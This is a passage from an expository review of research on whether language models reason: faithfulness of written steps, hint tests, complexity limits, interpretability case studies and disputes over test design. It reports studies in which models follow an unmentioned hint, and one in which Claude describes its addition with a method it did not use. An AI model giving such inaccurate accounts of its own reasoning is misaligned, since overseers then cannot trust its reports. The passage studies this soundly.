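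The maze and dot experiments mostly used models that researchers had trained for the purpose. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, studied ordinary reasoning models with public weights, and measured how much each step affects the answer. They made small random changes to the numbers in a step, then cut the text off there, added "The final result is", and recorded the probability of the answer that the model had given after its full text. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The score of a step is

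score = ½ (|a| + |b|)

where a is the change in probability when the earlier steps are intact, and b is the change when they are altered.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model gives 69 a probability of 98% after the step "84 − 15 = 69" and 90% after the altered step "84 − 15 = 71". These probabilities fall to 70% and 40% when the earlier step "7 × 12 = 84" is also altered. Then a is 0.08, b is 0.30, and the score is their average, 0.19. The second comparison matters because a step can be redundant when the other steps are intact but still be enough to produce the answer when they are altered.

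Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is at most 0.005, meaning that altering it changes the probability of the answer by half a percentage point or less on average. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of the decorative steps were self-checks, in which the model appears to verify its work. Accuracy barely changed when the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and asked again, but it fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps.

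Some of the low scores probably come from the method. The researchers asked for the answer straight after each step, so a step that sets up a later calculation could score close to zero because the model can't answer yet, whether or not the step is altered. Later steps did score higher on average. The deletion test has a related problem. If someone deletes "7 × 12 = 84" and keeps "84 − 15 = 69", a model will still answer 69, but it might never have written the second line without the first.

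Another of their results avoids this problem. They trained a smaller Nemotron model on its own solutions with the lowest-scoring half of the steps removed. On new MATH problems, it wrote an average of 488 tokens instead of 732, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but it is one third.) So the model didn't need everything it had been writing. But MATH is old and widely copied, and a model that can already recall or quickly calculate an answer has little use for steps. The percentages may be much lower on problems that are hard for the model.

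*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures steps differently, by generating many continuations from each point in the text and checking which answers they reach. This method also captures effects that a step has later on. When a reasoning model gave a wrong answer, that answer was settled at the start in 12.4% of responses, and in 59% it gradually became more likely as the text went on. For models without reasoning training, the share settled at the start was 1% to 3%. If the text only justified an answer the model had already reached, nearly all these wrong answers would have been settled from the start.

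### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers can also add a hint to a question and check whether it appears in the steps. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "An expert thinks the answer is B". If the model switches from C to B, the hint probably changed its answer. If the steps contain reasons for B but don't mention the expert, they are an incomplete account of why the model chose B. Some switches happen by chance, so a careful test also counts switches to options that nobody hinted at.

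Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test on reasoning models in 2025 and found that models could follow a hint without mentioning it in their intermediate tokens. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews such tests, describes another study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training. That study used only one kind of hint, in which the user suggests an answer. The review also reports that faithfulness varies with the task and the structure of the steps, so a single percentage for a model would mean little.

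Nwadike and colleagues think people read too much into these results. They cite an argument by Zaman and Srivastava that hint tests don't distinguish steps that leave something out from steps that have no effect on the answer. A hint might lead the model to write arguments for answer B, and those arguments might produce the answer. The steps would be incomplete but still part of the cause.

That is possible, and we can test it by measuring how much each step affects the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* did this and found that when a prompt contained a hint, most responses had no step that noticeably affected the answer. In those cases, the hint seems to have determined the answer before the model wrote the steps. This is a good reason to distrust a model's steps when the prompt suggests an answer. It is less relevant to a hard problem with no hint, because the model can't get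 the answer from the prompt.

### Right grids and stated rules

In Mitchell's coloured-grid test, models were asked to include an explanation in their answer, separate from their intermediate tokens. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, ConceptARC, which has 480 puzzles built around simple ideas such as "inside and outside". People saw the grids as pictures, while o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 mainly received them as numbers, with an arbitrary number for each colour.

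*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* gives rounded shares of intended rules, 70% for models and 90% for people. About 27% of the right grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The researchers couldn't classify another 19% of the people's rules. Excluding those, people gave the intended rule about 91% of the time.

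In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule happens to fit the examples, but it gave the wrong grid for the test.

Beger and colleagues consider the stated rules faithful because the grid matched the rule in over 90% of the cases they examined, whether the grid was right or wrong. The wrong grids are better evidence, because if Gemini had used the intended rule and made up a different one as an explanation, its grid would have been right. Several rules may lead to a right grid, so a match there is weaker evidence. A model could also find the grid in some other way and then describe it with a rule that fits, much as it can describe carrying the 1 in a sum it worked out differently. A direct test would be to change the rule in the model's text before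 it writes the grid, and see whether the grid follows the new rule.

The stated rules also varied between attempts. When the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category in all three runs for only about 55% of them. Each rule is therefore evidence about a single attempt rather than a fixed method.

A model that finds an unintended rule may still be reasoning. Gemini's rule depended on the content of the grids, and Beger and colleagues don't call such rules incorrect if they fit the examples. But a model that uses one may fail on new grids where the intended rule would work. Accuracy can also understate how often a model finds the intended rule. When the puzzles were given as pictures instead of numbers, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them but produced the right grid for only 29.2%.

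More test grids per puzzle would expose many unintended rules without relying on anyone's explanation. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, made 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best of several newer models with public weights got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Some of those failures would be slips in applying the right rule, since a model that had the rule and drew 90% of its grids correctly would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

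### Why some problems need written steps

The best argument that steps can matter comes from mathematical limits on what a model can compute without them. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so in a single pass it can do only a fixed number of operations in sequence, however long the problem is. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that this limits a single pass to problems in a class called TC⁰. These are roughly the problems that many simple units can solve by working in parallel for a fixed number of rounds.

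A transformer probably can't track an arbitrarily long shuffle in a single pass. Suppose someone puts five cups in a row and swaps two of them at a time, a thousand times. Each swap acts on the result of the one before, and under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no fixed number of parallel rounds is enough for shuffles of every length. A model that writes down the order of the cups after each swap only has to carry out one more swap on each pass. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that, under idealised conditions, a transformer that writes t tokens can carry out any computation that takes a simple computer t steps.

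Dots don't remove this limit. Pfau and colleagues explain that dots let a model do more work in parallel but can't carry a result from one pass to the next, because a dot is the same whatever the model has computed. A written token can carry a result because the model chooses it after one pass and reads it in the next.

So if a problem needs more sequential operations than a single pass allows, and the model solves it reliably without other software, the content of its intermediate tokens must have contributed to the answer. People might still be unable to read that content, since a model could record the order of the cups in a private code. Merrill, who also worked on the dots study, told Quanta Magazine that a chain of thought is not guaranteed to be meaningful.

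Kambhampati told the magazine that it makes no sense to him that a model would describe its reasoning step by step before giving a solution, because that is much harder than guessing the solution. He may well be right about questions that a model can answer in a single pass. But guessing is harder for a long shuffle, because a guess at the final order almost always fails, while writing down each swap is easy.

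The limit also applies to mazes, because deciding whether two points in a network are connected is another problem thought to lie outside TC⁰. If swapped traces carry no information about the maze, they are filler, and they should stop being enough to solve mazes as the mazes get larger. Valmeekam and colleagues used only 30 × 30 grids, so their results don't conflict with the theory.

Nwadike and colleagues build on these results. They define reasoning as a search whose length depends on the problem, so they expect it to need written steps. They consider those steps the best evidence available because outsiders can't inspect the internal workings of most leading models. They compare this situation to that of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could reason as well as ever after he lost his speech but needed a device before anyone else could follow his reasoning.

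Nwadike and colleagues propose changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes as it should. If it doesn't, they regard the steps as weak evidence. Kambhampati and colleagues also don't accept a plausible-looking chain of thought as proof, but they would train models for correct answers alone and have something other than the model verify those answers. Nwadike and colleagues instead want developers to train models whose answers depend more on their steps.

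### From small models to the largest

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that the model behind the unit distance proof reasons as a person would. He told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought and that anyone could look at it. But according to the magazine, OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. Even the original text would only let readers check whether the steps were valid. To find out whether the steps produced the answer, readers would also need to know what happens to the answer when the steps change.

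The maze experiments don't refute Bubeck either. They show that better accuracy after training on steps doesn't require valid steps, and that lesson applies to models of any size. But they are weak evidence of how often large models write irrelevant steps, because a maze model is trained only on mazes and copies a single format. A large model is trained on a vast amount of text in which people's written steps lead to their conclusions. Valmeekam and colleagues got similar results when they trained Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model, on the same mazes, but it is also small and was imitating traces the researchers had chosen.

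Increasing a model's size could make its answers depend either less or more on the written steps. A larger model can do more in a single pass, so more of its steps on easy questions will be unnecessary. But people also give larger models harder problems, and some of those need more steps in sequence than any single pass allows. The same model could therefore write steps it doesn't need for the question about Ana's pencils and depend on every step it writes in a long calculation.

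Researchers can find out by interfering with the text. If a model has written "7 × 12 = 84" and is about to continue, the possible explanations predict different results:

| Change to the text | The content of the steps produces the answer | The steps only provide extra computation | The steps have no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the steps | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | No change |
| Replace them with dots | Accuracy falls | Little change | No change |
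| Change 84 to 94 | Answers 79 | Answers 69 | Answers 69 |
| Swap in steps from another problem | Wrong answers that follow the new steps | Little change | No change |

These tests are informative only on problems that the model usually gets wrong without steps. On easier problems, it can answer correctly without using the steps, whether or not they have been changed. The pencil problem is useful for illustrating the method but too easy to be a good test. A model might also correct "7 × 12 = 94", as a careful person would. If it writes that there was a mistake and then answers 69, it may still be using the steps. An answer of 69 with no correction is much stronger evidence that it isn't.

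Altered text is also unlike anything the model would have written, and this difference may itself affect the output. Testers can reduce this problem by having the model write the same step many times and comparing what it writes after each version.

To run these tests, researchers must be able to see and change the intermediate tokens. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw intermediate tokens of their reasoning models, so outsiders can run the tests properly only on models with public weights, which usually aren't the ones with the most impressive results.

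## Looking for the computation inside the model

Two programs can give the same answers on a test and still differ on questions outside it. Suppose one program adds by carrying, and another looks up a stored answer for each pair of numbers below 1,000. A test limited to those numbers can't distinguish them, but a programmer could by reading the code. Reading a language model's code doesn't help in this way, because the code describes the same few operations whatever the model has learned. What the model has learned is in its weights, so interpretability researchers try to work out what the weights do.

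### Probing, intervention and circuit tracing

As a transformer processes a prompt, it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token, and each layer updates the list. Attention heads copy information from one token's position to another, and units called neurons process the information at each position.

A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict something from the activations, such as whether a square on a game board is occupied. If the probe works on new prompts, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. Activations carry a lot of information about the prompt because the model computed them from it, and a powerful probe may compute much of the answer itself. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026), probes could still recognise valid actions in Blocks World problems with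 more blocks than the models had trained on, but the models' ability to generate plans didn't match what the probes could recognise.

To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers change some activations partway through the computation and see what happens to the output. They can delete activations, add to them, or replace them with activations from a different prompt, which is called patching. A drop in accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because damage almost anywhere can cause one. The evidence is much stronger if the output changes to the particular answer that the altered information implies.

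Circuit tracing combines many such findings into a map of which components affect which others as the model produces an answer. The map is a hypothesis, which researchers test with further interventions.

### Addition on a circle

The best-understood example of a learned method comes from a tiny network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

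By examining the weights, the researchers found that the network turns each number into an angle. For a number a, it computes the sine and cosine of wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It then combines the angles for a and b with school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Each possible answer c gets a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/113. This is highest when c is the right answer. With k = 1, an answer off by 1 would score almost as well, because cos(2π/113) is 0.998. The network mainly used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five cosines count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by 1 scores about −2.0.

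Interventions confirmed this account. Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers removed the five frequencies, but performance improved slightly when they removed the other 95%. The general method had also developed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. Test accuracy did not reflect this for a long time, and jumped only when training removed the memorised part.

This result shows that training can produce a general method for at least one small task, but not which method another network will learn. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can lead networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for this task.

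### A board that nobody described

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one token, such as "E3", and the model had no information about the rules or the board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When they retrained it on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model wasn't just recalling games.

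They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe was wrong for 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe, trained on a network with random weights, was wrong for about 26%, and always guessing "empty" would be wrong for 47%. Even an untrained network therefore carries some information about the board, so a probe's accuracy means little without this kind of comparison.

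The stronger evidence came from changing the model's activations until the probe's output showed, for example, a black disc in place of a white one. The researchers then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 if the model had kept its original predictions. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game could reach, with an average of 0.06 errors, so recalled games can't explain the result.

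Simple probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, had failed in this study because the researchers looked for the colours a person would use to describe the board. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the model instead represented squares as "mine" or "yours", relative to whoever was about to move. Simple probes for those categories were over 99% accurate.

#### How general is the representation?

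Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board, so the finding doesn't depend on one architecture. But a model may represent the board well and still compute it piecemeal. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe a neuron, found in earlier work, that follows a rule about four particular squares. If someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, it marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. A person would instead learn one rule about lines of discs and apply it anywhere on the board.

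Singh and colleagues fitted short rules of this kind to every neuron in one of the model's later layers. The rules described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. Deleting the neurons for one pattern of discs mainly harmed predictions of moves that were legal because of that pattern. The harm was often only partial, so the model must have other mechanisms too.

The model may still have a general method. A transformer has to check every square in a few layers, mostly in parallel, so it would need many copies of a general rule, one for each place on the board. An electronic adding circuit also consists of simple local checks, none of which can add on its own. Whether the copies together amount to the general rule depends on whether they cover every case.

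A similar dispute concerns a model of taxi rides. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of turns through Manhattan. The best model made legal turns 99% of the time, but the street map they reconstructed from its outputs was jumbled, and the model did much worse when they forced it to take detours. They concluded that it was very far from having recovered the true map.

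*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) found a largely accurate map inside the same model. The model's activations encoded nearly all of the 4,516 intersections. The researchers also inserted the activations for an intersection and then a legal turn. For 76.6% of streets, the signal for the correct next intersection grew the most. The model also had a separate "compass" for the direction of the destination. Without the compass, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

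The signals for different intersections overlap because they share a small part of the activations. On long rides far from the destination, the signal for the taxi's current position weakened, and the signal for a wrong intersection sometimes became more active. The model then made a turn that would have been legal at a different intersection. Removing the interfering signals cut the probability of illegal turns by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

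Beckmann and colleagues call the map "highly faithful", which seems fair for the intersections but somewhat generous for the streets. Their finding still undermines the inference that a tangled output implies a tangled map. However, a good map is of little use for giving directions if the model loses track of the taxi's location.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Each of these models was trained on a single artificial task. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chatbot model that Anthropic released in 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It might do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas, "capital" and Austin.

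Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model whose units, which they call features, are active less often and are easier to interpret. They labelled each feature by looking at the texts in which it was active, and grouped features with similar meanings. For the Dallas prompt, the main connections were these:

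1. The "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features.
2. The features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes names of capitals.
3. The "Texas" features and the capital-promoting group together activate features that promote "Austin".

There was also a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the two explanations are both partly right.

The researchers then suppressed groups of features in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the capital-promoting group, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the capital-promoting group made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

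In the most informative test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and recorded which features represented California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas". A direct association between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer, but we would expect it if the model looks up the capital of whatever state its activations represent.

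The model recalls one fact and uses it to determine which other fact to recall. This is a very short piece of reasoning, and both of its steps rely on memory.

The same method produced evidence of planning. Before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for the possible last words "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Changing those features changed how the line was likely to end. A model that outputs one token at a time can therefore prepare for a later one, though the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

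Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are the successes. Even in those, each map covers only a small fraction of what the model does. The way they intervene on the model also guarantees some of the effects, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as "Sacramento". The examples show that the model sometimes works this way, but we can't infer from them how often it does.

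### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku also answers 36 + 59 correctly without writing any steps. The researchers found two main routes from the numbers to the answer:

- A rough route combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and activates a feature for sums near 92.
- An exact route combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and activates a feature for sums that end in 5.

The answer, 95, is the number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, as schools teach. But the map of the model's computation contained the two parallel routes instead.

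Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add because adding improved its predictions. Nothing in training required its explanation to match its method, so an inaccurate explanation isn't evidence that the model merely guessed.

Components of the exact route were also active in text that contained no arithmetic question. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation started at minute 6 and would last about 39 minutes. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model was predicting the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998. A template for questions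 of the form "36 + 59 =" would not apply to a citation, so this is good evidence that the model reuses the same piece of arithmetic in different contexts.

### Many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a more sceptical conclusion about Llama3-8B and three other models. They first used patching to find the components that matter for arithmetic. While a model processed "226 − 68 =", they replaced one component's activations with those from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the output moved from 158 towards 38. In Llama3-8B, the selected components accounted for 96% of the model's performance, and only about 200 neurons (1.5%) were needed in each of the later layers.

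Many of these neurons followed simple rules. One was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the probability of those answers. Combined with two hypothetical neurons, one favouring answers that end in 8 and the other favouring answers below 165, it would single out 158, though none of the three can subtract. The researchers could match 91% of the most important neurons to a recognisable type of rule. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. These heuristics were already the main mechanism early in training, and the researchers saw no later switch to a more general method like the one in the modular addition network.

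This matches the earlier explanation, a collection of partial rules. But partial rules can combine into an exact method if they leave no gaps. Claude's two routes are also partial rules, and together they can do more than either can alone. Different numbers that end in the same digit are at least 10 apart, so if the rough estimate is never wrong by more than 4, the last digit always picks out the right sum, and the two routes together are as exact as carrying.

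Llama3-8B represents each number up to 1,000 as a single token, and Nikankin and colleagues tested only problems within that range. Their study is strong evidence about how these models solve short arithmetic problems in one pass. A model that writes out a long calculation may follow a general procedure across its written steps, even if it uses a collection of separate rules for each step.

Tian Ye, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied multi-step problems under better control by training small models from scratch on computer-generated school mathematics problems, which included quantities the answer didn't depend on. The models usually wrote solutions without unnecessary calculations. Using probes, the researchers could identify which quantities a model would need before it wrote its first step, and could already detect some mistakes at that point. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025),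 in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, cite this work as evidence that models compute what they need instead of memorising templates. That seems right for these models, since a fixed template can't identify the relevant quantities in a new arrangement. But most of the internal evidence comes from probes, so it is less direct than the Sacramento swap, and a chatbot trained on ordinary text may have learned something different.

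### Is there a direction for reasoning?

If reasoning and recall left different traces in the activations, researchers could check which one a model was using without tracing a circuit for every answer. Hong and colleagues looked for such a trace in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They collected questions that mostly require reasoning, such as mathematics problems, and questions that mostly require memory, such as facts about people. They then subtracted the average activations for one set from the average for the other:

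r = mean activations (reasoning questions) − mean activations (memory questions)

The result is a direction in the space of possible activations, and questions from the two sets fell mostly on opposite sides along it. GPT-4o also rated how much reasoning each question in one benchmark required. These ratings correlated with the questions' positions along the direction at 0.84 for Llama3-8B and 0.75 for Mistral-7B.

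Adding a multiple of r to the activations tended to improve answers to reasoning questions, and subtracting it tended to improve recall. The largest improvement was for Gemma2-9B on reasoning questions from a multiple-choice benchmark, from 29.2% to 44.7%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the improvements were only 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points.

These interventions show that the direction affects performance, but not that it switches a model from memory to reasoning. The two sets of questions differ in subject and vocabulary, and pushing a model's activations towards those typical of mathematics might help with mathematics for other reasons. The evidence is particularly weak in one test, where the researchers took 184 questions that Llama3-8B had got wrong and whose position disagreed with GPT-4o's rating, moved the activations to the other side, and raised accuracy from 0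 to 21%. A score of zero can't get worse, so any disturbance that changed some answers could have raised it. Moving the activations by the same amount in random directions would have been a useful control.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested the idea on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, with 400 questions. A single direction separated mathematics questions from factual ones with 99.75% accuracy. But a simple classifier that used only the words in the questions reached 96%, so the direction may mostly track what a question is about.

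Nabi also compared the model with a version that someone else had trained further by reward. A single direction still separated the questions almost perfectly, but the direction had changed. The average cosine similarity between the old and new directions was 0.45, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. This matters for DiRL, a training method that measures the direction once and keeps it fixed while the model changes. Nabi didn't test whether this makes DiRL less effective. Nabi also didn't intervene on the activations, so the study doesn't show whether either direction causes reasoning.

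Other work suggests that a single direction in a model's activations could at most show that some reasoning was going on, not whether the steps were right. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) examined models as they worked through a tree of true-or-false statements, where each answer depended on two earlier ones. The activations needed at least three dimensions to hold the two earlier answers and the new one, and the direction that separated true from false changed from one statement to the next.

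Separating reasoning from recall may be part of the problem. In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), writing intermediate tokens let models correctly answer factual questions that were otherwise practically out of reach. A question's complexity poorly predicted how much this helped, so the benefit came mainly from better recall, not from breaking the question into parts. Recall was also part of the reasoning in the Dallas example.

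### When a mechanism deserves the name

The working definition of reasoning requires steps that depend on a problem's content and work on unfamiliar problems of the same kind. Researchers can test the first condition by changing an intermediate result and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. Finding the same components active in other problems is evidence for the second. Claude's addition does well on both conditions. The modular addition network also meets both, but its "problems of the same kind" are just 12,769 pairs of numbers. The stricter definition by Nwadike and colleagues would exclude all these cases, because a model can't vary the number of steps in a single pass.

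Circuit tracing has begun to find small pieces of the kind of mechanism Shanahan wanted to see before trusting a model's arguments. But each map explains only one token of one response, and a proof may run to thousands of tokens, so the Dallas result doesn't explain how a model proves a theorem.

The names of internal features can also be wishful mnemonics, in McDermott's sense. Researchers label a feature "Texas" after looking at examples of text, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that their labels are very rough and miss considerable detail. They chose the labels before measuring the effects of their interventions, so the results could have shown that the labels were wrong. If "Texas" had been a bad name for those features, replacing them with "California" would probably not have produced "Sacramento". Hong and colleagues' name for their direction, "Linear Reasoning Features", has less support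 because it comes from the type of question they used to find the direction.

Automating the labelling adds another risk, which is that the model may remember a published label instead of inferring it from the evidence. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) gave Claude the results of experiments on a circuit that other researchers had already described, and asked what each part did. For one attention head, Claude's answer included the phrase "name mover", the head's published name. To test whether Claude had inferred this from the experiments or remembered it from its training data, the paper randomly scrambled the experimental results, which should make a label inferred from them less accurate.

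## Telling a failure to reason from a fault in the test

A faulty test can hide an ability as well as create the appearance of one. Psychologists have long faced this problem with infants. Jean Piaget observed that infants younger than about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth. He concluded that they don't yet have object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects still exist. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* explains that many later researchers disagreed. Young infants may understand that the toy is still there but forget to look for it, or they may be unable to coordinate the movements needed to uncover and grab it.

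This objection relies on the distinction between competence, the ability a system has, and performance, what it shows on a particular test. In *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence so that it can apply to machines, as the computational capacity to meet some standard of success under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while a well-prepared student who panics performs badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers look for success without competence in language models but almost never for failure despite competence.

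### Small models and grammar

In a 2024 study that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested language models' grammar in two ways. They showed a model two sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and asked it to answer 1 or 2 depending on which was better English. They also measured the probability the model gave each sentence, without asking it anything. Models often did better on the second test. Some small models gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability but did poorly when asked to choose between the two.

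To answer the question, a model has to understand the instructions, compare the sentences and match its choice to a number. Millière and Rathkopf call this an auxiliary task demand, something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. They say such a demand must lower performance and be conceptually independent of that ability. Judging sentences on request meets both conditions, since people who can't judge sentences this way can still use grammar correctly.

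In this case, the model's probability estimates were the best evidence of its competence, but they don't show how the model arrived at them. A program that only counted word pairs would also get this example right, because "child has" is more common than "child have".

Sentences that separate the subject from its verb are a better test. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled such sentences better than language models did when one clause was nested inside another. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt in 2023, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The models may have learned something from the examples, but people could also have learned something from their training.

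### Two anthropocentric errors

Millière and Rathkopf describe two errors that come from using people as the standard. The first, Type-I anthropocentrism, is to assume that a model must lack an ability if it fails a test meant to measure it. Besides auxiliary demands, they mention two causes of failure. A model may have too few tokens to do the computation, as in the experiments with dots, or memorised answers may interfere with a general method, as they did for a while in the modular addition network.

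Tokenization places a demand on models that people don't face. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz point out in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* that a model may receive "100" as a single token rather than as a row of digits. If numbers are cut into groups of three digits starting from the left, 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while 891234 becomes 891 and 234. The last group of the first number contains only units, but the last group of the second also contains tens and hundreds. Starting from the right splits the first number into 1, 234 and 567, which line up with the groups of the second. Voudouris and colleagues cite a finding that grouping from the right can greatly improve models' arithmetic. The models must therefore have been able to do more arithmetic than their original scores suggested, although a fully general method would also work with the awkward grouping.

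Type-II anthropocentrism means dismissing a method because people don't use it. The modular addition network used sines and cosines, which people don't use to add hours on a clock, but it got nearly all the unseen sums right. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a method should be judged by whether it is general. They wouldn't credit a huge table of memorised sums with competence at addition, because it couldn't handle new ones.

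An unfamiliar method can turn out to be narrow. *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations* (Rane et al.) describes a 1967 experiment in which chimpanzees saw a sample and then had to pick the item that matched it. They were right over 90% of the time, but further controls showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about which item to pick in which case. In a similar task, pigeons memorised the answers when there were 24 items but switched to a general rule when there were hundreds. So the same animal can learn either kind of method, depending on how varied its training is, and much the same was true of the small transformers that learned regression.

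### Apple's puzzles

The best-known dispute about a faulty test began in June 2025, when *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that reasoning models fail completely on puzzles above a certain size. The researchers, who worked at Apple, chose puzzles partly because they suspected contamination in mathematics benchmarks. They suspected it because models had done worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although people had done better.

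One of the four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two were Blocks World and a puzzle about swapping two groups of checkers. A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole solution wrong.

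On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. As puzzles neared the size at which reasoning models failed, the models began to write fewer intermediate tokens, though they were well under the token limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities" for planning.

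A puzzle's size alone didn't determine whether the models could solve it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. But it failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, and typically made its first mistake around the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. That would fit pattern completion, but it doesn't easily explain the failure with three pairs, because that version closely resembles the classic puzzle about three missionaries and three cannibals.

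### Which objections held up

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by Claude Opus, objected that Apple's experiments were badly designed. One objection was plainly right: Apple's researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles, since six or more pairs can't cross the river in a boat that holds three. Their revised paper leaves out these puzzles but keeps the one with three pairs, which can be solved.

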